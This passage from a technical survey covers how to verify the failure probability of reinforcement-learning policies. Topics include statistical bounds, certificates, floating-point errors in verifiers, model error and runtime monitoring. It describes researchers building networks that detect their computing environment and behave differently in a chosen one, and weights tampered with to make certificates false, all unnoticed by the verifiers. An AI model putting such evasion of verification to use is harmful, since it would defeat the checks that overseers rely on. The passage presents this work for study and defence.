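| Exact value | Every run from each listed start state | Rounding, early stopping, software bugs | A value clearly above the limit shows that the policy breaks it. No value usually means that memory or time ran out. |
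| Sound upper bound | Every start state in a region, up to the horizon | The bound may be far above the true probability | A bound above the limit leaves the question open. |
| Statistical estimate | One start state or one distribution of start states | The interval misses the true value with probability up to δ | An interval wholly above the limit shows a violation at the stated confidence. One that includes the limit calls for more runs. |
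| Certificate | Every start state in the initial region, usually for any number of steps | The proved probability may be far from the true one | A failed search leaves the question open. |

A policy can be perfectly safe even when the upper bound on its failure probability is above the limit. For example, Bacci and Parker's bound for the bouncing ball fell from 0.63 to 0 when they used octagons. Showing that a policy breaks a limit of 0.01 requires a lower bound above 0.01 or enough simulated failures. If 300 of 10,000 simulated runs from one start state end in a crash, the 95 per cent Clopper-Pearson interval starts at about 0.027, so we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the policy breaks the limit from that state.

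A failed certificate search gives even less information about the policy, since a good policy may have no certificate that training can find and the verifier can confirm. Badings and colleagues' verifier can reject a valid certificate because it compares the lowest value V might have in a cell with the highest average V might have one step later.

In the corridor, a program that tried only certificates of the form bˣ⁻³ could never prove a requirement of 0.993, even though the robot meets it. Counterexamples from a learner-verifier loop are also easy to misread, because they show where the candidate V fails, and the policy may still be safe in those states.

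### The policy checked and the policy deployed

Mazouni and colleagues define the agent's action as the most probable one, and much of the work they review does the same. A deployed system that samples its actions follows a different policy from the one checked. Suppose the network in the corridor with wet and dry floors always walks on a dry floor and walks with probability 0.1 on a wet one. Checking only the most probable actions gives a hazard probability of 0.000013, whereas Gross and Spieker's method for stochastic policies would give 0.000053, four times as high.

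Further training also produces a new policy, even if it changes few actions. In the taxi experiment described earlier, edits that corrected most of a network's actions lowered the probability of meeting the requirement from 1 to 0. Compression, which removes weights or stores them with fewer digits, can change the chosen action wherever two actions have close scores.

Rechecking a changed policy can take little compute if the first check saved the necessary records. For a finite chain and a deterministic policy, the tool can run the changed network on every state in the old chain. If the network chooses the same action in all of them, the chain and the probability stay the same. Otherwise, the tool has to rebuild the chain. For a certificate, the tool can keep V and rerun the verifier with the new policy. This avoids training a new V, but verification may fail even if the new policy is safe.

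### Proofs in real numbers and networks in floating point

A network's outputs can also differ from those assumed in its proof even when its weights haven't changed. Proofs usually treat the network's calculations as exact, but computers round after every floating-point operation. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give a simple example in *No Soundness in the Real World*. In 32-bit single precision, a computer evaluates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ as 0 instead of 1 because it can't store 2²⁴ + 1. If it subtracts before adding the 1, it returns 1. The result of a long sum in a network can therefore depend on the order in which the hardware adds the terms.

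Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can make a proof false in practice. They tested image classifiers with the verifier MIPVerify, which uses mixed-integer programs, as Bacci and Parker do for policies. For a given image, MIPVerify tries to prove that no small change to the pixels alters the network's answer. Jia and Rinard darkened each image until the proof only just succeeded. They then found the altered image that came closest to changing the answer, and added tiny random changes to it until rounding error changed the network's answer.

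Jia and Rinard tried this on 64 images with five standard implementations of the network, and in 82 of the 320 cases they found an altered image that the verifier had ruled out. The number ranged from 8 of 64 for one implementation to 32 of 64 for a faster one with larger rounding errors. They warn that proving robustness to slightly larger changes than necessary is not a guaranteed remedy without a known limit on the rounding error.

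These images lay at the edge of what the verifier could prove, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary proofs fail. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for such failures in three ordinary image classifiers. The certifier was formally verified and used a Lipschitz constant, which overestimates a network's sensitivity. This overestimate leaves some room for rounding errors, and Murray found false certificates only for pixel changes of about two millionths or less. A search of the certified test images found none at the sizes of change that people normally test.

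The result was different when an attacker could choose the weights. Murray added a huge constant to the values in one layer and cancelled it in the next. In exact arithmetic this has almost no effect, but in floating point it magnifies the rounding errors about a million times. The altered digit classifier was still right on 98.33 per cent of test images, down from 98.40 per cent. The certifier's results did not change, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were now false. For a classifier of colour photographs, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9 per cent, were false.

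Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or order of the calculations and behave differently in a chosen computing environment. All the verifiers they tested missed the change in behavior. Using more digits in the verifier would not help, because the deployed network would still use fewer.

These studies concern single answers from classifiers, and none measures the effect on a policy's failure probability. For a certificate, though, the effect is easy to bound. If rounding changes the policy's action by at most r, the next state changes by at most L_f · r, and V by at most L_V · L_f · r. In the earlier example, with L_V = 2, L_f = 1 and a fall in V of 0.05, a rounding error of one millionth changes V by at most 0.000002. The verifier can add this amount to its margin with almost no loss, but it needs a proved value of r. Murray's method calculates such a limit for classifiers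 by keeping the exact network's Lipschitz constant and adding a separate bound on the rounding error.

COOL-MC largely avoids the problem because it records the actions the network returns, including any effects of rounding. A deployed system could depart from the recorded chain only if it rounds differently and two actions are nearly tied in some state.

Another option is to verify the program code that runs the network, including every rounding step. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight software verifiers on 912 small programs with known answers. On average, the verifiers gave the correct answer for 11 per cent of the programs and a wrong one for 3 per cent. Most could not reliably handle more than one network layer at a time, so this approach is not ready for trained policies.

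### An unsafe set drawn too small

A policy can meet the requirement and still cause the harm its designer wanted to prevent. Suppose cell 10 of the corridor is the top of a staircase, and the designer labels only that cell as unsafe. The robot is longer than one cell, and its front wheels hang over the first step when it is in cell 9, so the unsafe set should contain both cells. The robot reaches cell 9 before the goal with probability 7/511, or about 0.0137, as in the shielding example.

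With the designer's label the probability is 0.0068, so the robot meets a limit of 0.01, but it fails with the right label. The policy, the transition probabilities and the calculation are correct, and a more precise checker or a machine-checked proof would give the same misleading pass.

*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) describes three properties that the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes. "Intent" means that the specified behaviour matches what people want, "correctness" means that the system meets the specification, and "acceptability" means that anything the system does beyond its specification has no unacceptable effect on safety. Model checking addresses correctness. Tambon and colleagues note that the scheme is hard to enforce because it has no checklist of criteria.

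One can still test how much a result depends on which states the designer labeled unsafe. In the corridor, adding cell 9 to the unsafe set doubles the hazard probability, and adding cell 8 as well doubles it again, to 0.027. If the robot meets a requirement only with the smallest of these sets, the requirement is worth re-examining. Watching simulated runs that count as successes can also reveal harms that nobody thought to label.

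### A small risk repeated many times

A probability per run can look negligible until one counts the runs. If each run fails with probability 0.001 and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 runs is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

To keep the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 runs below 1 per cent, each run's failure probability has to be about 0.00001 or lower. Even the 99.9999 per cent guarantees that Badings and colleagues proved would allow a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure in a million runs. Whether a failure probability of 0.01 per run is acceptable therefore depends on how often the system runs and how bad a failure is.

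Runs are not always independent. Suppose that one day in ten is icy, that each run on an icy day fails with probability 0.01, and that no run fails on other days. The average failure probability is again 0.001 per run. If all 1,000 runs take place on the same day, the chance of any failure is only about 10 per cent, but if that day is icy, about ten runs will fail. The expected number of failures is 1, the same as for independent runs. If 0.001 is instead an upper bound that holds for every run, whatever happened in earlier ones, then the chance of any failure is at most 63 per cent, even if the runs are not independent.

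The same calculation applies within a long run. Bacci and Parker's cruise-control experiment used a horizon of seven steps, and a run of 1,000 steps contains about 143 blocks of that length. Even if the probability of failure were at most 0.01 in every block, whatever state the block started from, the probability of failure over the whole run could be as high as 1 − 0.99¹⁴³, or about 76 per cent.

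### A published guarantee that was false

All these results also depend on the theorem behind the method. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020), by Andrew Clark, contained a theorem about keeping a noisy system safe forever. It uses a barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The controller must keep the average rate of change of h at or above −h, so on average h can fall only slowly near the edge. Without noise, this condition keeps the system safe because h at time t is at least h(0) · e^(−t), which never reaches zero. According to the theorem, a noisy system that meets the same condition also stays in the safe region forever, with probability 1.

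So, Clark and Fan (2023), in *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold*, disproved the theorem with a simple example. A particle moves randomly along a line, with no tendency in either direction. The safe region is x ≥ 0, and h(x) = x. The average rate of change of h is 0, which is above −x for every positive x, so the condition holds. But from any positive starting point, the particle eventually crosses 0 with probability 1, whereas the theorem gives a failure probability of 0. The theorem fails because the condition limits only the average movement, and the noise is as strong at the edge of the safe region as anywhere else.

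The mistake was in a proof by induction, which showed that a bound held between each time h crossed a fixed level and the next. This covers all of time only if the crossings continue through all of time. A randomly moving particle that reaches the level crosses it infinitely often in the same instant, so the induction never gets past that instant.

Five later works used the false guarantee, according to So and colleagues, who also repaired the condition by adding a term for the noise. Under the repaired condition, the controller must push the particle back with a force that grows roughly like 1/x as the particle nears the edge. A force that grows only like 1/√x is also unbounded, but it is too weak. Real motors have a maximum force, so if the noise persists at the edge, they can't guarantee safety with probability 1. The error doesn't affect the supermartingale certificates described earlier,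 which prove probabilities below 1 and use a different argument.

Clark co-wrote the correction. The counterexample takes a few lines, but reviewers and later users had missed the error, so publication alone is weak evidence that a theorem is right. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, would not have accepted the induction without a proof that the crossings cover all of time.

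### Errors in the software and how to catch them

Model checkers can also return wrong answers because of rounding. In *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Hartmanns (2021) tested PRISM, Storm and mcsta on a five-state chain. The true probability was 0.5 + 10⁻¹⁸, which violated the requirement of "at most 0.5". The usual 64-bit numbers can't represent this value and round it to 0.5. PRISM and Storm, in their default settings, wrongly reported that the requirement was met. Storm with its option for sound results and mcsta with an algorithm that is sound in exact arithmetic made the same error. PRISM and Storm gave the right answer only with certain other settings, such as exact fractions.

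A rounding error of 10⁻¹⁸ is harmless in itself, but such errors can grow in some models, so Hartmanns modified the model checker mcsta to round lower bounds down and upper bounds up. If the threshold being checked lies between the two bounds, the right answer is "unknown", but none of the three tools appeared to check for this case.

Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, removed more of the possible errors. Interval iteration repeats the usual step-by-step calculation from below and from above until the two results nearly meet. They used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that the algorithm, its low-level code and its rounding are correct. The program runs about as fast as ordinary checkers. They also report an omission in the published description of another supposedly sound algorithm.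 It affected only one of 78 benchmark models, so ordinary testing could easily have missed it.

A simpler approach is to leave the model checker as it is and have it return evidence that a small, separate program can check. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) developed such evidence for finite models in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*. To prove upper bounds on a chain's hazard probabilities, the checker returns one number per state. The number is 1 in the hazard, and in every other state it is at least the average of the numbers one step later. In the corridor, the values of h from the first section meet this condition. For cell 3, in units of 1/1023, the average after one step is 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 15 = 7, the number for that cell. Anyone can check the nine middle cells by hand without knowing how the computer found the numbers.

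For lower bounds, Chatterjee and colleagues also require a distance for each state, which shows that the hazard is reachable from every state with a positive number. Without this requirement, giving every cell the number 1 would seem to prove that the robot always reaches the hazard, because each number equals the average one step later. The requirement rules out this proof because the goal cell has the number 1 but no path to the hazard.

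They added this to Storm and wrote a separate checker, which they proved correct in Isabelle/HOL. Storm solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark cases. Producing the evidence with exact fractions took at most about twice as long as solving the model alone, and the checker usually needed less than 30 seconds for models with up to a million states. The chains in Gross's 2026 studies have at most about 28,000 states, well within this range.

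Tools that verify neural networks have no equally complete remedy, but researchers now test them on networks with planted counterexamples. *SoundnessBench* (2024) contains such networks, with counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. A verifier that reports a proof for one of these networks must have a bug. The benchmark exposed bugs in three well-established verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a version of it, proposed by the team behind one of those three verifiers. A verifier that passes may still have other bugs.

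Even a machine-checked result covers only part of the process. Murray checked the theory in a proof assistant, with help from generative AI, but the Python program that issues the certificates has no such proof. Chatterjee and colleagues did not verify the part of Storm that turns a model description into a list of states and transitions. If COOL-MC recorded a wrong action while building a chain, the certificate would correctly prove a probability for the wrong policy. A second program could catch this error by querying the network in every state and comparing its actions with the recorded ones.

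## Whether the probability holds when the environment model is wrong

The corridor robot's hazard probability of 0.0068 holds only if the slip probability is exactly one in three. If a worn wheel raises the slip probability to 0.4, the same policy reaches the hazard with probability 0.042, about six times as high.

### What an error costs in the corridor

For a general slip probability q, each cell towards the hazard adds r = (1 − q)/q times as much probability as the one before it, so

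h(3) = (r³ − 1)/(r¹⁰ − 1).

| Slip probability | r | Hazard probability from cell 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2.33 | 0.0024 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 0.0068 |
| 0.35 | 1.86 | 0.0111 |
| 0.36 | 1.78 | 0.0147 |
| 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.0419 |

When the slip probability is near one in three, raising it by one percentage point raises the hazard probability by about a third of its value. The robot meets a limit of 0.01 on the hazard probability only if it slips less than about 34.6 per cent of the time, so the slip probability had to be measured to within 1.3 percentage points.

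A certificate tolerates some error in the environment model, but tighter certificates tolerate less. With V(x) = bˣ⁻³, the average of V after one step is V(x) · ((1 − q)/b + q · b), which is below V(x) exactly when q is below 1/(1 + b).

| Base b | Proved reach-avoid probability | Proof fails from a slip probability of | Bound is false above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.9414 | 0.400 | 0.414 |
| 1.9 | 0.9888 | 0.345 | 0.350 |
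| 1.94 | 0.9903 | 0.340 | 0.345 |

If the true slip probability is 0.4, the robot reaches its goal safely with probability 0.958, which is below the bound of 0.989 that the certificate with base 1.9 gives on paper. A designer who expects errors in the model might therefore prefer base 1.5, which gives a weaker bound but holds for every slip probability below 0.4. The last two columns differ slightly because a bound can still be true when its proof fails. At a slip probability of 0.347, the proof with base 1.9 has failed, but the robot still reaches its goal safely with probability above 0.9888.

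### How small errors add up over a run

A general bound needs a measure of the error in one step. One such measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of next states. For slip probabilities of 1/3 and 0.4, this distance is 1/15.

Suppose the distance between the model and the real system is at most ε in every state. We can then simulate both side by side, drawing their random outcomes so that they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε. They stay together for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ. As long as they are together, either both have failed or neither has, so the probabilities of failing within k steps differ by at most

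1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

For ε = 0.001 and k = 1,000, this is 0.63. A model that is accurate to within 0.1 percentage points at every step may therefore provide almost no information about a run of 1,000 steps.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved a more general version of this bound and showed that no smaller bound holds for all systems. In their example, one system stays in its starting state forever, while a nearly identical one moves to a marked state with probability ε at each step. If the marked state is a failure, the first system never fails, and the second fails within k steps with probability exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

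Most systems are less sensitive than this. In the corridor, changing the slip probability from 1/3 to 0.4 gives a bound of 0.75 after twenty steps, but the actual change is less than 0.04. If runs end, we can also replace the horizon with the average length of a run. The two simulations can separate only while the run continues, so the probability that they ever separate is at most ε times the average number of steps. The walking robot takes 8.8 steps on average, so an error of 0.001 in the slip probability changes its hazard probability by at most 0.0088 over any horizon, and the actual change is about 0.0002.

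The distance must cover every set of next states. Bian and Abate show that a weaker measure from earlier work gives no useful bound. That measure treats a chain of states as one group if each differs from its neighbour by at most ε. The states at the two ends of the chain can then behave in opposite ways, so the probability of reaching a target within two steps can be 0 in one system and 1 in the other.

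### Ranges learned from data

The simplest safeguard is to give each uncertain probability a range and compute the worst case with an interval MDP, as in the section on continuous states. If the slip probability is between 0.3 and 0.4, the robot's hazard probability is between 0.0024 and 0.042, even if the slip probability varies from cell to cell. A limit of 0.01 falls inside this range, so the result does not show whether the robot meets it.

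Whether a transition's probability range includes 0 can matter more than the range's width. Suppose the robot sometimes jams and frees itself with a probability between 0.01 and 0.1 per step. It eventually gets free, so the jam doesn't affect any probability without a step limit. If the range is 0 to 0.1, the robot stays jammed forever in the worst case. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* draws this distinction for requirements about infinite runs. If every range either excludes 0 or is exactly 0, the analysis reduces to that of an ordinary MDP.

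Ranges can come from recorded steps. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, count how often each action led to each next state and subtract a margin from each observed frequency. After n trials with an allowed error of δ, Hoeffding's bound gives a margin of

√(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

The reduced frequencies add up to less than 1. The method counts the missing probability as failure when calculating a lower bound on the chance of success, and as success when calculating an upper bound. In one example, an action has a 50 per cent chance of success but succeeds in only one of its first five trials. With δ = 0.1 the margin is 0.48, so the method shows only that the action fails at least 32 per cent of the time. After 500 trials, the range for the chance of success is about 0.45 to 0.55.

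As with the intervals from data described earlier, if all the ranges are right with a given confidence, the worst-case value holds in the real system with at least that confidence. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) proves this for policies computed from a learned set of models. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds such a set from a fixed dataset, for cases where the agent can't gather more data, and uses the set to compute a shield.

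How much data this takes depends on what one assumes. Suppose an operator records 1,000 runs of the corridor robot, or about 8,800 steps, and observes slips in exactly one third of the steps. If the floor is equally slippery everywhere, all the steps count towards one estimate. The slip probability is then below about 0.346 at 95 per cent confidence, and the hazard probability is below about 0.010.

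If each cell might have its own slip probability, the same data give a much weaker bound on the hazard probability, about 0.06. The robot visits cell 9 only about 21 times in 1,000 runs, so the upper limit on the slip probability there is 0.69. A safe policy rarely visits dangerous states, so its own records contain little data about the states where model errors matter most.

*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) shares data across transitions systematically. It expresses the transition probabilities as formulas in a few unknown parameters and uses all the data to narrow those parameters down. This gave substantially tighter ranges than treating each transition separately. But if cell 9 is more slippery than the rest, a model with one shared slip probability gives a narrow range around the wrong number.

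### Transitions that never occurred in the data

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that counting can't show that a transition is impossible, even after many trials in which it never occurred. The usual remedy is to assume a smallest probability, p_min, for any transition that exists. It then takes about 3/p_min trials of an action in a state to rule out a given unseen outcome at 95 per cent confidence, or about 3,000 trials for p_min = 0.001. These trials can't rule out transitions rarer than p_min, so the assumption that there are none has to come from knowledge of the system.

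Ashok and colleagues measured how much such knowledge helps. They ran their method on 16 benchmark problems for 30 minutes each. They gave one version of the program the number of next states each action could lead to, and gave the other only p_min. The table shows the remaining gap between the lower and upper bounds on the probability for some of the problems. A gap of 1 means that the run gave no information about the probability.

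| Benchmark | States | Gap, number of next states known | Gap, number unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| zeroconf | 670 | 0.00007 | 0.059 |
| csma-2-2 | 1,038 | 0.0013 | 0.285 |
| wlan-0 | 2,954 | 0 | 0.867 |
| firewire | 83,153 | 0.0057 | 1 |

The gap fell below 0.1 on all 16 problems with the extra knowledge, but on only 6 without it. These bounds are for the best possible behaviour. A fixed policy is an easier case, because the program doesn't have to learn about actions the policy never takes.

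### One certificate for a range of models

A certificate can also cover a range of environments. Mallik and Žikelić treat each unknown parameter as an extra part of the state that stays fixed during a run. A certificate V(s, u) then depends on both the state s and the parameter u, and must meet the usual conditions for every u in the range. This step, which they call parameter flattening, turns a family of models into a single larger model, so existing kinds of certificate and their proofs still apply. In the corridor, the certificate with base 1.5 already covers every slip probability up to, say, 0.39 without depending on the slip probability. Letting V depend on u helps when different values of u need different certificates.

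Their program writes V as a polynomial with unknown coefficients and asks a solver for coefficients that meet the conditions. If the solver finds none for a range of parameters, the program cuts the range in half and tries again on each half. It sorts the resulting pieces into those where some controller reaches the goal with the required probability and those where every controller has at least a certain probability of missing the goal.

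In the experiments, a point starts between 2 and 3 on a line, and the target begins at 90. The controller adds a push of between 0 and 0.6 at each step. The unknown parameters are a constant drift and the strength of the noise. With the faster of two solvers, the program settled 85 per cent of the parameter range in 83 to 144 seconds, depending on the variant. When it had to settle 87.5 per cent, one of the three variants did not finish within the 15-minute limit.

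These problems have one position variable and no neural network, and the method requires a polynomial model. It also lets the controller depend on the parameter, as if a robot knew how slippery the floor was. A check of a trained policy would have to use the same policy for every parameter value.

One of the two certificates printed in the paper also fails its own conditions. It is supposed to show that the point stays below 90 with probability at least 0.1, whatever the controller does. But with a push of 0.6 and a drift of −0.125, the point advances by 0.225 per step on average, so V rises when it should not, and the point reaches 90 almost every time. The other certificate is valid. Readers can check such certificates separately with a few lines of arithmetic.

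### Reusing a certificate after a local change

Sometimes an operator knows where the environment has changed but not how, such as when water has spilled in one room of a warehouse. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) shows how much of an old certificate still holds in such cases without retraining.

Let m be the lowest value of V in the changed region, and suppose m is at least 1. Until a run enters that region, it follows the old dynamics, so the maximal inequality still applies, and V reaches m with probability at most 1/m. Runs on which V stays below m never enter the region and reach the goal as before. If the certificate originally proved a probability p, it therefore still proves

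min(p, 1 − 1/m).

This bound holds whatever happens in the changed region, even if the robot stops there forever. Lutz and colleagues prove that the old certificate can't give a higher bound without some knowledge of the new dynamics. If m is below 1, none of the original guarantee remains.

Suppose V has base 1.9 and cells 7 to 9 of the corridor change. The lowest value of V in those cells is 1.9⁴ ≈ 13.0, so the proved probability falls from 0.989 to 0.923. If every run that entered these cells failed, the true probability would be 0.945. If only cell 4 changes, the proved probability falls to 0.47, because nearly half of all runs pass through that cell. A change in cell 2 correctly leaves no guarantee, since every successful run has to cross it.

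The experiments used a nine-room floor plan and nine neural policies, each of which moves a robot from one room to the next. Lutz and colleagues changed one of seven rooms at a time, which gave 63 combinations. Their method still guaranteed a probability of 0.59 on average. Training a new certificate from scratch proved only 0.51 and took about 15 minutes, roughly a thousand times as long as their method. The retraining treated the changed room as unsafe, so both methods assumed the worst case.

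Refining the old certificate took less time than starting again and gave the best average result. It helped most where the old certificate was loose, with low values in rooms the robot rarely enters. The formula then greatly overestimates how often runs reach those rooms.

The method is also useful for planning a new route. In one example, a spill reduced the guarantee for the robot's usual path across the warehouse to zero. Combining the guarantees that still held showed that another path had a probability of at least 0.33. The method requires knowing where the change is, but some changes, such as a worn wheel, affect the dynamics in every room.

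### Monitoring a certificate during operation

If nobody knows whether anything has changed, the remaining option is to monitor the system as it runs. A certificate requires V to fall on average, but V can still rise by chance, so a single rise doesn't show that the certificate has failed. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that accumulates the evidence by betting.

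The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. Before each step, it chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1. After the step, it compares the change in V with the change that the certificate allows, and divides the difference by the largest loss possible in that step. This gives a score W, which is never below −1 and is positive if the change in V was worse than the certificate allows on average. The monitor then multiplies its wealth by 1 + λW, and raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 0.05.

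If the certificate's condition holds, the average score is at most 0, so the wealth can't grow on average however the stakes are chosen. The wealth is then a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1. By the same maximal inequality that proves the certificate's probability, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5 per cent over the whole life of the system. This bound doesn't require a model of the real environment, because V can't fall below 0, which limits the possible loss.

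In the corridor with base 1.9, if we ignore the tiny required decrease ε, each advance scores −1 and each slip scores 1.9. The average score is 2.9q − 1, which is positive exactly when the slip probability q is above 0.345. Suppose the true slip probability is 0.4 and the monitor always stakes 0.08, which is close to the best stake. An advance multiplies its wealth by 0.92 and a slip by 1.152. The wealth typically takes about 460 steps to reach 20, or about 35 deliveries if it carries over between them. In that time, the robot enters the hazard once or twice on average.

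The monitor's advantage is much clearer when failures are rarer. In a corridor of 30 cells, with the same start and slip probability of 0.4, the robot reaches the far end about once in 80,000 runs. Nobody would detect the worn wheel by counting accidents, but the monitor would still raise an alarm after about 30 deliveries because it responds to ordinary slips.

The real monitor has to learn the best stake from past scores. Giacobbe and colleagues compared three ways of doing this: weighting all past scores equally, giving more weight to recent scores, and giving more weight to scores from states near the current one. They changed the dynamics of several systems and counted alarms in 50 runs per setting. The table shows three systems for which they could calculate exactly when the certificate's condition failed. LQR is a standard type of linear controller.

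| System and change | Share of steps with a violation | Equal weights | Recent scores | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 25% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 38% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 11% | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| LQR, 5% weaker control | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| LQR, 20% weaker control | 100% | 50 | 50 | 50 |

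Favouring nearby states helps when the condition fails in only part of the state space, because good scores elsewhere would otherwise hide the bad ones. Alarms did not always come quickly. In the building, they typically came after 3,043 observations with the smaller loss and 732 with the larger one.

They also tested 16 neural policies and certificates from Badings and colleagues under changed dynamics. When the monitors checked only that V did not rise on average, the one that favours nearby states raised an alarm in 43 per cent of runs and the other two in about 11 per cent. Requiring V to fall by at least 0.001 per step raised all three rates above 75 per cent on the same runs. The alarm rate therefore depends strongly on how fast V is required to fall.

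### Why silence from the monitor proves nothing

With 5 per cent weaker control, the LQR system violated its certificate at every step, yet all three monitors failed to raise an alarm in more than half of the runs. The violation was too small to distinguish from noise in the time available. The number of steps needed for detection is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the average score, so a violation half as large takes about four times as long to detect. In the corridor, a slip probability of 0.36 already makes the bound of 0.9888 false. Even with the best stake, the monitor would typically need about 6,000 steps, or nearly 600 deliveries, to raise an alarm.

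The monitor also tests only the states that the system visits. The robot takes a step in cells 7 to 9 only about once every four or five deliveries. If the floor became slippery only there, hundreds of deliveries without an alarm would be weak evidence about those cells, even though the hazard is next to them.

An alarm means that the proof no longer applies, but its conclusion may still be true. In one of Giacobbe and colleagues' examples, a robot climbs a hill towards a target, and its certificate requires it to advance by 0.005 per step on average. Any extra slipping on the slope breaks this condition, but the robot still reaches the target eventually with probability 1 as long as it has some chance of moving forward at every point. What the system should do after an alarm is an open question, and the researchers list repair and shielding as future work.

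### States and variables that the model leaves out

Using ranges for the probabilities still requires the model to have the right states and transitions. Suppose a door in cell 2 is sometimes open and leads to a second staircase. The model has no transition through that door, so no range for the slip probability can represent a fall through it.

A missing variable is harder to notice. Suppose the slip probabilities are still 1/2 on a wet floor and 1/6 on a dry one, but the floor stays wet or dry for a whole run. The model doesn't include whether the floor is wet, and the policy walks everywhere. If about 18 per cent of runs take place on a wet floor, the robot slips in one third of all recorded steps. With more data, the estimated slip probability would converge to 1/3 and the calculated hazard probability to 0.0068.

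The true probability of reaching the hazard is 0.053, because the robot reaches it in 30 per cent of the wet runs and almost never in the dry ones. This is higher than the 0.042 allowed by a slip range from 0.3 to 0.4. A range from 1/6 to 1/2 would cover the truth, but it would raise the upper bound on the probability of reaching the hazard to 0.3, and the overall slip frequency gives no reason to choose a range that wide. The order of the slips would reveal the problem, since they would cluster in certain runs. Including whether the floor is wet in the state would fix it.

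Robots have many variables that an environment model can leave out. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) describes differences between simulated and real observations, and delays in motor response that most simulators ignore. With a delay, the next state depends on earlier commands as well as the current one. A state that leaves out those earlier commands is then not Markov, so no choice of transition probabilities makes the model correct.

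### Tests on physical machines

The direct test would be to compute a policy's failure probability, run the policy many times on a real machine, and compare the computed probability with the observed failure rate. Studies that do this are hard to find. The closest ones verify a controller in simulation and then show that it works on hardware.

*Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) measured the gap between the simulator and the hardware and added it to the simulator as uncertainty. It then verified controllers against this uncertain model and ran them on small wheeled robots and a four-legged robot. All the demonstrations succeeded, which supports the approach, but a few successes can't distinguish a failure probability of 1 per cent from one of 10 per cent.

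In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) trained neural policies for a cartpole and a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone). They used statistical model checking to show, with 99 per cent confidence, that at most 1 per cent of simulated scenarios break a safety limit or fall short of a minimum reward, which takes about 460 random scenarios without a violation. Each time a policy passed, they enlarged the region of starting states and trained further. The final regions were 6 times as large as a mathematically certified one for the cartpole and 224 times as large for the quadrotor.

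On the real machines, the final policies balanced the pole from three starting distances and flew the drone through a series of waypoints, with and without a large fan blowing at them. Curcio and colleagues report rewards, settling times and tracking errors, but no failure rate to compare with the 1 per cent limit. Confirming that limit on hardware with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300 runs without a failure.

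The controller with the mathematically certified region relied on a simplified linear model and failed on the real drone in the wind from the fan. A neural cartpole policy from the first stage of training passed the statistical check but could not balance the pole in the deployment test, perhaps partly because its check covered a smaller region of starting states. The first-stage policy trained with noise added to observations and actions did balance the pole. For the drone, neither first-stage policy completed its course, even in a second, more detailed simulator.

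A real corridor robot would be cheap enough to test directly by counting accidents. In 1,000 runs, a hazard probability of 0.0068 should give about 7 accidents, and the exact 95 per cent interval for 7 accidents is 0.0028 to 0.0144. That result would rule out the hazard probability of 0.042 for a worn wheel, but it would not show whether the robot meets a limit of 0.01, because the interval includes values on both sides of that limit.

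## Whether the methods can reach large networks and general-purpose agents

An agent built on a large language model lacks the features that made the corridor example easy to check. Its network has billions of weights, it reads a long record of its earlier steps, and it acts on websites, files and people that nobody has modeled mathematically. Each method can handle some of these difficulties, but none can handle them all.

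| Method | Many states | Large network | Memory | No written environment model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact checking | Must list every reachable state | One query per state | Feasible if the memory has few settings | Needs a finite model |
| Interval abstraction | Groups states, but regions multiply with each variable | Must analyse the weights | Adds variables | Can learn ranges from data for a few variables |
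| Simulation | Needs no list | One query per step | Carries the memory along | Needs a simulator |
| Certificates | Need no list, but the grid grows with each variable | Must analyse the weights | Adds variables | Need known dynamics |

### Many states and slow networks

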